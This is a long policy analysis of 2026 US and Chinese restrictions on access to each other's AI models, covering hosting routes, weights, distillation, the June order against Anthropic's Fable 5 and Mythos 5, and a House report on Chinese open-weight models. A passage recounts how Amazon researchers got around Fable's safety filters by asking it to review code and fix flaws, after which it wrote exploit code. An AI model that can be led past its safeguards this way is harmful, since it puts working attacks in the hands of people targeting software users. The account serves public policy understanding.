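# Proposed US and Chinese restrictions on access to each other's AI models

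## How AI models cross borders and where governments can stop them

In 2026 the United States and China began to treat advanced AI models as goods whose movement across borders they might control. In June the US government cut foreigners off from two American models for eighteen days, and its officials have since discussed ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. In October China published draft export controls covering 23 AI technologies. Few of these measures are binding yet. Most are drafts, or plans that people close to the talks have described anonymously to reporters.

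AI models are hard to stop at a border. Customers on another continent can use a model remotely while it stays on its home servers, or the model can be released as a file that thousands of people copy in an afternoon. A government that wants to keep a model in or out must give orders to different people in each case.

### Models and their weights

The models are the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. They take in text, and often images, and produce text, computer code or actions on a computer. Nearly everything such a system can do comes from its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A developer starts with random numbers, runs a huge amount of text through the system, and adjusts the numbers slightly whenever its predictions are wrong. Training takes a lot of specialised chips and money, but the resulting weights can be stored in a file and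 copied. DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025, has 671 billion weights, which take up about 700 gigabytes and fit on an external hard drive. Running R1 at full size takes a server with roughly eight top-end AI chips, which a mid-sized company can rent by the hour.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can run the model and train it further to change its behavior. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights and sells only the use of the model. Open-weight models, which include Moonshot AI's Kimi and much of Alibaba's Qwen family, have weights that anyone can download, run and modify. The split does not follow nationality exactly. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai each have both closed and open models, as AsiaOne noted in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). In the United States,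 Meta and Nvidia publish open weights.

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The set of models that qualify changes as newer ones appear, which affects any rule that tries to cover "the best" models.

### Four routes to a foreign user

| Route | Who holds the weights | Who sees the user's data | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted from abroad: the user reaches the developer's computers over the internet | The developer | The developer | The developer, at any moment |
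| Local cloud: a cloud company in the user's country runs the model and sells access | The cloud company, under contract if the model is closed | The cloud company, and the developer only as far as the contract allows | The cloud company; for a closed model, the developer too |
| Download: the user copies open weights and runs them | The user, and everyone else with a copy | Nobody outside the user's organisation, unless the software around the model sends data out | Only the user |
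| Licensed installation: the developer puts a closed model on the customer's own machines | The customer, often in a locked form | The customer | The customer; the developer only through the licence |

When people talk about using an AI, they usually mean hosted access. The user types into an app or a website, or a company's software sends requests through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call on another. Either way, the text goes to the host. When Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, released its Fable 5 model in June, it required customer data to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. Likewise, when an American uses DeepSeek's own app, the text goes to computers in China.

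The host can also end the service quickly. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

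Running a foreign model on a cloud in the user's own country changes who sees the data but not the model itself. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent, says it runs its few Chinese models only through approved service providers based in the United States, according to a statement in AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). By that account, Alibaba neither hosts the model for Airbnb nor receives its data, so knowing that a company uses Qwen is not enough to tell where its customers' messages go. The developer of a closed model can still control access when another company owns the computers. Anthropic sells Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that after the June order ended, Anthropic had to restore Fable 5 on those clouds as well as on its own platform.

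Once someone downloads a model, its developer no longer controls that copy. Thomson Reuters, the Canadian company that owns the Reuters news agency, told the agency's reporters that it had "substantially retrained" Qwen and runs it entirely inside its own infrastructure. Neither Alibaba, Qwen's developer, nor the Chinese government could withdraw that copy. Companies can also build new models from downloaded ones. Anysphere, an American company, built the Composer 2 model in its coding tool Cursor on a version of Kimi, so a programmer who pays for Cursor is using hosted access to an American product built on Chinese weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, wrote that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without any sign of its origin. The committees compare this with Huawei's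 network equipment, which took years and billions of dollars to remove, but which inspectors could at least find.

Licensed installation, the least familiar route, suits a bank, hospital or ministry that wants a closed model but cannot let its records leave its premises. The developer delivers the weights under contract, and may encrypt them or tie them to a licence key that expires. Once the model is running, the developer can enforce the contract only by letting the key lapse, withholding updates or going to court.

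The way a model reaches its users determines where a government can intervene. The developer's government can stop hosted access by sending a letter to one company. The user's government has no authority over that company, so it has to block the website or have the app removed from stores. If a local cloud offers the model, the user's government has a domestic business to regulate. With open weights, the developer's government has its best opportunity to intervene before publication. Afterwards, only the users' governments have anyone to regulate, either the users themselves or the cloud and software companies that serve them. Licensed installation is most like an ordinary export because it involves a seller, a contract and a named buyer.

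Even if a model's weights stay at home, developers abroad can copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The trainer needs a large number of the stronger model's answers, which hosted access can supply, but does not need its weights. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused China of taking American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale", an accusation that centres on distillation. Distillation is one reason some in Washington want to control even the use of hosted models.

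### Four directions of restriction

A government can limit foreigners' access to models made in its own country (an outbound restriction) or limit domestic use of models made in the rival country (an inbound restriction). The US and China can each do both, which makes four possible restrictions, and each has at least one real example.

| | Leaving the country that made them (outbound) | Entering the rival country (inbound) |
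|---|---|---|
| American models | Washington barred foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (in force 12 to 30 June 2026) | Beijing requires providers to register generative AI services that they offer to the public (in force since August 2023) |
| Chinese models | Beijing would add 23 AI technologies to its export control list (proposed, October 2026) | Washington would make companies disclose publicly that they use Chinese models (reported, November 2026) |

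The two governments set different limits on foreign access to their countries' models. The American order restricted access by nationality. Foreign nationals could not use the models even inside the United States, and Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access along with everyone else.

The Chinese draft would amend China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers. A ministry spokesperson said the test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside, according to the state news agency Xinhua (Xie and Huang, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). Installing a restricted model on machines abroad would therefore count as an export, though a company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence, a simplified permit meant to be granted on filing. Selling the same model's answers through an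 API, an app or a website would not count. Lightweight versions that run on the user's own device would not count either, although this fits the test poorly because some weights presumably do go abroad.

MOFCOM had been considering a similar approach since the summer. In July, OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* summarised a press account of talks in which regulators consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu on limiting foreign downloads of model weights while still letting foreign customers use the models.

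The American plan for restricting Chinese models coming into the country is mild. The Treasury and Kratsios's office have discussed making companies such as Airbnb post a notice on their websites, but AsiaOne could not establish whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule. The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) described a stricter measure, a ban on DeepSeek that covers government agencies and affects private companies only by the example it sets.

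The Entity List, maintained by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled American items without a licence. It does not govern what Americans obtain from those organisations, although ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), relaying an Axios story, described listing Chinese laboratories as a step that would effectively block American access to their technology. Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, is already on the list, and Americans can still download the weights of its newest open model from the internet.

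### How things stood before 2026

The leading American developers stayed out of China largely by choice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google left mainland China off the lists of places where they offer their models. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from there in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions to majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. The companies set these limits in their terms of service, and no American export rule in force required them.

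Washington's controls dealt with chips instead. BIS began restricting Chinese access to advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules in the following years, as the newsletter AI Central recounts. In January 2025 it published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced computing exports. The rule would also have required licences for sending the weights of the most powerful closed models to much of the world, but it did not cover open weights. The Trump administration rescinded it that May, days before the compliance date, so companies never had to comply with this first American attempt to control weights themselves. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) mentions a rule that BIS issued on 16 November 2026 on remote access to advanced chips through data centres in third countries. That rule covers renting computing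 power, not using American models.

China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require companies offering services to the public in China to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities if the services could influence public opinion. The measures also let the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, call for technical blocking of foreign services that do not comply. They do not cover research or a company's internal use. A Chinese engineer could therefore download Meta's open-weight Llama and experiment with it at work, but an American company could not lawfully offer the Chinese public a chatbot running on its own servers without registering.

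Chinese models met almost no obstacle entering the United States. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that let anyone use it commercially, modify it and distil from it. Several American states and federal agencies took DeepSeek's app off government devices during 2025, but private companies could still download the model's weights. Low prices and improving performance helped Chinese models spread abroad. By October 2026 the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many models, were all Chinese. Large companies often buy elsewhere, so the ranking is a poor guide to the whole American market. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the economy and that much of that use was hard to track.

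### Timeline, June to December 2026

"Reported" here describes measures known from press accounts rather than from a published government text. The registration duty comes from the ministry's question-and-answer text, which iFeng published as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The closing date for comments comes from AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

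- 12 June (in force until 30 June): Washington bars foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- 8 July (reported): MOFCOM has met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to top models.
- 20 July (reported): US officials weigh procurement limits and security warnings against Chinese models.
- 16 October (proposed): MOFCOM publishes draft controls on 23 AI technologies, with comments open until 15 November.
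- 16 October (in force): Chinese exporters must register before exporting the listed technologies, pending final rules.
- 24 October (reported): A US government ban on DeepSeek covers government agencies.
- 20 November (reported): US officials discuss making companies disclose their use of Chinese models.
- 20 November (proposed): Two House committees recommend tracking Chinese models in use and penalising illicit distillation.

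## The case for keeping American frontier models from Chinese users

The case for restriction rests on how well the strongest models can now break into computers. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend networks. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos lacks some of the safeguards that make Fable refuse dangerous requests. According to Anthropic, Mythos finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that in one test Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit (a program that uses a flaw to break into a system) for an already public flaw in the core of Windows.

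An intelligence service normally has to recruit and train people for this work, and few people can do it. Hosted access lets a customer pay for the same skill one request at a time. On this view, an American company that sells access to a Chinese military unit, or to a firm the Chinese state can direct, has handed over a weapon even though the weights never left its data centre. Officials also worry that customers will distil the model, but the misuse argument would hold even if distillation were impossible.

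### Who wants what withheld

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, issued an order against Anthropic because officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy its models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global (2026) reported. The order covered foreign nationals from every country, although both men had a small group in mind.

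The America First Policy Institute (2026), a think tank close to the administration, supports the milder step of giving vetted defenders early access to new models, so that the government can learn what a model can do and protect infrastructure before everyone has it.

The Remote Access Security Act, sponsored by Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, is the closest thing in Congress to a general restriction. It mainly targets Chinese companies that rent advanced chips through the cloud, but it would let BIS regulate remote access to any item under its export rules, which could include a model. The bill was still pending in June, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Other members accept that the government has a security interest and want to see its evidence. Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and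 Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin sent Lutnick twelve questions in their *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026).

The laboratories agree with much of the premise. Anthropic objected to the June order but said in the same statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a process set out in statute. Its own ban on majority Chinese-owned customers is stricter than American law and covers even a Singapore subsidiary owned through other firms. When Anthropic announced the ban in September 2025, it argued that Chinese law can compel Chinese-owned companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services. It also feared that they would use Claude to train competing models or build products that eventually serve the military.

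That reasoning treats a Chinese-owned games studio like a defence contractor. The legal compulsion applies to both, but it is much less clear that Beijing would want anything from the studio's account. A customer that hides its ownership can lose its account but does not break any export rule. OpenAI screens by location instead, and it gives its least restricted cyber models only to vetted researchers, government partners and companies.

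### The 2025 rule on weights

Washington first tried to control AI models by controlling the files that contain them. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule set its threshold for closed models at 10^26 training operations. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and the total is a rough measure of how much computing went into a model. Developers know the total before release, which makes it convenient for regulators, but two models with the same total can differ a good deal in how well they hack.

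The rule applied only to model weights, so a customer in Shanghai could have sent prompts to a model in Virginia without a licence. When the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, it said the rule had "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Mayer Brown describes the result as a policy of non-enforcement. Whether the rule was rescinded or merely unenforced, officials had no published control on AI models to apply when they wanted to restrict Fable and Mythos a year later.

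### From release to recall and back

Anthropic had been restricting access to its strongest cyber model since April, when it gave an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 partners under Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. In early June it announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fable was the version for everyone else, with filters covering cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before the release and approved it.

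Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around the filters. Anthropic said it amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm this and told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call".

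In a letter on 12 June, Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology to foreigners on American soil, so Anthropic's own foreign staff lost access. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

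The order was an "is informed" letter, with which BIS can privately tell one company that it now needs a licence. The Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop chip exports to China, as Just Security noted, but never for an AI model. Lutnick cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had not used that power before. Lutnick also cited a BIS regulation about goods that might reach military intelligence services in listed countries, including China and Russia. He gave no evidence for the risk he named, and Anthropic complained that officials had described the jailbreak to it only verbally.

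Anthropic and the government already distrusted each other. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by putting the company on a national security blacklist. Two days after the order, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick to lift it. Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day.

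The US government restored access to Mythos 5 first, while Fable, the weaker and more heavily filtered product, remained unavailable. Semafor reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) that on 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions named in an annex to his letter. The permission covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic, and the wording Semafor quoted made no exception by nationality. Semafor also reported that American officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company.

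On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Fable now passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also causes more false alarms during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that account is right, the department had treated as inadequate filters that its own testers thought well of. Kessler had pointed to CAISI when members of Congress asked him who in the department assesses such risks.

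In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on standards for future releases. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing it and offered no hearing or appeal.

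### Who can use these models now

Since 30 June, Anthropic has not needed an export licence to give foreigners access to either model. It still limits Mythos to a short list of users and coordinates any expansion with the government. Anthropic kept the same split for the next versions, making Fable 5.1 generally available on paid plans but offering Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations, according to the technology site tbreak (2026). The table shows access as of the 5.1 versions.

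| Customer | Fable | Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| American organisation on the approved list | Yes | Yes |
| Any other American company or person | Yes | No |
| Company in an allied country | Yes, wherever Anthropic sells its service | No; Anthropic is discussing wider access with the government |
| Person in mainland China | No, under Anthropic's terms | No |
| Company majority-owned by Chinese firms, in any country | No, under Anthropic's terms | No |

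The June order restricted access by nationality. The restriction that remains is Anthropic's, and it is based on location and ownership. A Chinese citizen working for an American firm in California can use Fable, but a Chinese-owned firm next door cannot.

OpenAI had a similar but quieter experience. On 26 June it previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

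### An unpublished framework

The administration had meanwhile begun work on a general procedure through Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. The order invites developers to show the government their strongest models up to 30 days before release and to choose, together with officials, "trusted partners" who get the models early. It directs security agencies to design a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is above the threshold and therefore a "covered frontier model", according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence for releasing a model.

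Accounts differ on how voluntary the procedure is. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter, who said the administration was now deciding which companies could have the newest models. One of them said that future early-access programmes would need explicit government approval for each partner. A White House official told CNBC that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies". But when Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler what would make the next laboratory come forward, Kessler answered that companies know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A company deciding whether to volunteer has both that answer and what happened to Anthropic to consider.

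Officials briefed a handful of companies on the finished framework on 4 August and said they would not publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders could not tell, among other things, which models it covers or whether it limits sharing with foreign governments. Most of what the public knows comes from people in the briefings. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that a covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that the framework does not clearly define "state of the art". In September another source told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

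The list of trusted partners is also secret. It was unclear in August whether any foreign government could be on it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework does not cover open models, although The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials were considering including them.

The framework is an odd way to deny models to China. It lets officials examine a closed model and selected organisations use it early, but no known part of it stops Chinese customers from using the model after general release. The framework fits better with the more modest goal of giving American defenders a few weeks' head start.

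Think tanks on the right and left have complained about the secrecy. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the executive order as an involuntary preapproval regime in practice. The liberal Center for American Progress comes to nearly the same conclusion, but adds that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review.

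### Is using a model an export?

It is unclear whether the government could lawfully repeat the June order. Export law covers sending things abroad, and when a customer abroad prompts a hosted model, only the answer leaves the country. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export as long as they transfer no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the bureau still had those opinions on its website in June. The Remote Access Security Act also suggests that BIS lacks authority over remote access, since Congress would have little reason to grant a power that the bureau already held.

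The deemed-export theory also has a problem, because the regulations require a "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner, and a Fable user sees neither the weights nor the code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as a release if it reveals nothing about how the technology works. The government would probably reply that Fable's answers do reveal the technology, since a customer with enough of them can rebuild part of the model, a process called distillation. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing Fable to ordinary software. Engineers can, with effort, recover a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the regulations still exclude that version from deemed exports.

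Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested treating a model's individual answers as the controlled technology when they contain information necessary to develop a controlled item. This addresses the danger more directly, because an attacker wants the exploit. But Lutnick's letter named the two models and no particular outputs.

The order's scope is also a problem, because the military intelligence regulation concerns users from a list of countries and Lutnick applied it to Canadians. An order barring customers tied to the Chinese or Russian military would have fit the regulation far better, though Anthropic would then have had to identify them. The four House members also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires before the department names an emerging technology. Kessler later confirmed that there was no interagency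 review and said none was required.

One customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the Commerce Department's authority. The department withdrew the controls a week later, so the order was no longer in force.

### What a rival would gain

The behavior that set off the June order was probably already available in China. When Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, and Amazon and the government both reviewed the evidence with the company.

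Officials could fairly answer that their concern is broader than the particular flaws. Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, so a filter that fails once may fail again and expose much more. Anthropic itself wrote that someone will probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of blocked abilities. The argument for restriction therefore depends on how much more capable unfiltered Mythos is than the models a Chinese agency can run at home.

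For much harmful work, an American frontier model has little or no meaningful advantage over a model that anyone can download. A downloadable model can already find simple flaws in code and write exploits for some of them, as Kimi K2.7 did in Anthropic's tests. It can also write a convincing phishing email. A model that is some months behind is usually good enough for most of the slower work of a military staff, such as translating captured documents or planning supplies. An agency can also run such a model on its own machines, where no American company can watch. To use hosted Fable, it would have to send its targets and code to Anthropic, which could study them and close the account.

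A narrower set of harms plausibly requires the best model. These include finding many unknown flaws in well-defended software and turning a newly announced flaw into a working exploit before users have installed the patch. Even for these tasks, the public evidence of a gap between the best model and weaker ones is thinner than the rhetoric suggests. The 31-minute Windows exploit is impressive, but Axios gave no time for a weaker model on the same task, so it is hard to know how much of the speed is unique to Mythos.

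Chinese developers are also narrowing the gap. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) reported that by July GLM 5.2, a downloadable model from Zhipu, was level with models from leading American laboratories on certain cybersecurity benchmarks. CNBC reported the same month that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. Neither report compared the Chinese models with Mythos on the hardest hacking tasks.

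Supporters of restriction have a good reply: a few months matter a lot in cyber operations. A flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about is valuable until someone repairs it. If defenders alone have the best model for six months, they can find and fix many of the flaws that a rival's model would later find, and those repairs last after the rival catches up. If a Chinese agency gets the model on the same day, it can use the flaws at once and install backdoors that remain after the flaws are repaired. Even a short lead can therefore have permanent effects. A news article quoted by the blogger Currier put the American lead over Beijing at six to 12 months at most when Mythos was new. The article attributed the figure only to "recent estimates", so the figure deserves little weight, but the argument also works with a shorter lead.

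The value of a lead is a strong reason to limit Mythos to vetted defenders and exclude Chinese state agencies, but a weak reason to deny the filtered Fable to every foreigner. A lead is useful only if defenders use it to fix flaws, and the order also cut them off from Mythos for two weeks in June. Allies lost access too, and their cyber capabilities suffered, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Glasswing was expanding into more than 15 countries because much of the world runs the same software, so a flaw found by a German or Korean partner also gets fixed on American computers.

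## The case for keeping Chinese models out of American systems

Two House Republicans make the fullest argument against Chinese models: Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the select committee on China. In a joint report published on 20 November 2026 after a seven-month investigation, they argue that American companies are adopting cheap Chinese models for sensible reasons, that Beijing wants them to, and that by the time the country regrets it, the models will be in too many products to remove quickly.

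The chairs acknowledge that companies have good reasons to choose Chinese models, writing that a foreign technology of this kind "spreads because it solves real problems for real customers". A travel company that uses one may save money on customer service, and its own share of any national risk is tiny. But thousands of companies can each choose sensibly and still leave the country exposed, which is a common reason for a government to step in. The chairs also accuse Chinese developers of copying American models and warn that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss, but the argument about dependence doesn't rely on either claim.

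### The Huawei and ZTE precedent

In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE directly threatened American networks. Phone companies went on buying it anyway, especially small ones in rural areas, since it was cheap and did the job. Congress voted in 2018 to keep the equipment out of federal agencies, and at the end of 2020 it set aside $1.9 billion to help carriers "rip and replace" what they had installed. This was far less than the programme's full cost, which the House Homeland Security Committee puts at $5 billion, and Congress did not provide the last $3 billion until December 2024.

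Some of the risk remained even then. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks* that Chinese telecoms firms had kept footholds in American networks despite the federal crackdowns. The chairs also cite DJI, the Chinese drone maker. Police departments, farmers and power companies had come to rely on its cheap drones before the federal government restricted new foreign-made drone models in December 2025.

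The early part of this history resembles the spread of Chinese AI. The product is cheap and good enough, customers adopt it to save money, and it keeps spreading while officials voice alarm. The chairs' lesson is mainly that removal gets more expensive with every installation, so a government that waits for proof of harm may pay more than one that acts on reasonable suspicion. AI is also harder to trace than telecoms equipment, because companies can modify and rename a model.

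The comparison fails because downloaded weights do not depend on their supplier. A phone network needs its equipment maker for years after the sale, for spare parts, software updates and sometimes engineers who log in remotely. American officials worried that the maker or its government could use that continuing access to spy on the network or shut it down. A downloaded copy of Kimi would still run in ten years even if Moonshot had gone out of business.

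A company can still come to depend on the next version, because models age fast and a business that has built its products around Kimi or Qwen will want the upgrades. The chairs point to two signs that upgrades may get harder to obtain. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models. If the upgrades stopped, the American company would have a working but increasingly outdated model, and it could choose when to replace it. The chairs say replacement "can take months of work". That is a substantial task for a company that has retrained the model on its own data, but it is much less work than rebuilding a rural phone network.

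The comparison with Huawei fits hosted Chinese services much better, because the supplier stays involved. War on the Rocks noted that most users of Chinese open-weight models run them on computers they control, while many others use apps that route data through servers in China. The chairs focused on open-weight models inside American companies, where the comparison is weakest on the supplier's control but strongest on traceability.

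### The letters to companies

Garbarino and Moolenaar opened the investigation on 29 April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere. Six days earlier, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had alleged Chinese distillation in a memo. The Anysphere letter concerned Composer 2, the Kimi-based model in the coding tool Cursor. The chairs argued that distillation can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards, so an American product might rely on capabilities taken from an American laboratory.

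Airbnb had said publicly that it used Qwen because it was "fast and cheap". The chairs replied that American firms adopting such models were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state", as quoted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) included a stronger claim, that the two companies' decisions "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day". That claim is weak for Airbnb's customer service agent but more plausible for Anysphere's Cursor, since programmers may use it to write software that ends up in a bank or a power company.

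The chairs' tone had changed by late July, when they wrote to DoorDash, the food delivery company, whose co-founder had said that it routed some tasks in an internal system through Kimi. They now accepted that companies might want Chinese models because they were capable, cheap and easy to customise, and because using them avoided reliance on a handful of proprietary suppliers. They asked for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications", according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). They also began to ask whether Washington had left companies and network defenders to choose between American models that were expensive or restricted and Chinese ones that were cheap and capable. The government had imposed such a restriction a month earlier, when it cut off Fable and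 Mythos.

The chairs kept that question in the final report, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), which covers their evaluation of American policy on open-weight models as well as the Chinese models themselves. They obtained documents, written answers and internal evaluation records from three companies, heard classified briefings, and consulted cybersecurity executives and American frontier developers. Three companies are a small sample of American business, and the frontier developers compete with the Chinese models. Outsiders also can't check the material in the classified annex.

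### Whether Beijing planned it

The chairs' fourth finding is that open-weight release is "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence", backed by state policy and money. They cite an instruction from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also quote researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", which means making it hard for users to switch away. The chairs write that leading Chinese developers are losing a lot of money, and that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help them keep selling at prices American developers struggle to match.

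The State Council's instruction is good evidence that the Chinese government wants Chinese models to spread, but weaker evidence of why any particular company released one. A developer has a commercial reason to give its weights away if it trails the market leader and foreigners distrust its hosted service. Meta had a similar reason to release Llama. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* found a wide range of actors behind China's open-weight models, with varied plans for making money from them and no certainty that any will work in the long run. The academy researchers' phrase may describe a plan, or it may be a strategic interpretation of what companies were already doing for their own reasons.

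The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, takes a position closer to that of the chairs. Its March working paper, *Two Loops* (2026), presents open AI as a strategy that reinforces China's industrial dominance. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) cites Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, as saying that China was using state policy and capital to kill competition.

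For a company worried about losing upgrades, it hardly matters whether a developer stops releasing new versions out of hostility or because it went bankrupt. Intent would matter more in a crisis, such as one over Taiwan, when Beijing might order Chinese developers to cut off American customers at the worst moment. Even then, the order could affect only hosted access and future releases.

### What the chairs recommend

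The chairs make twelve recommendations in five groups. Under "Build the American Alternative" they propose an American open-weight initiative, which restricts nobody. "Know What Is Running" covers tracing models. According to Smalley, the recommendations include a standard for documenting where models come from and an AI bill of materials, which lists the models and other components inside a product. A company could comply and keep using Qwen, but its customers would know, and the records could help enforce a later ban.

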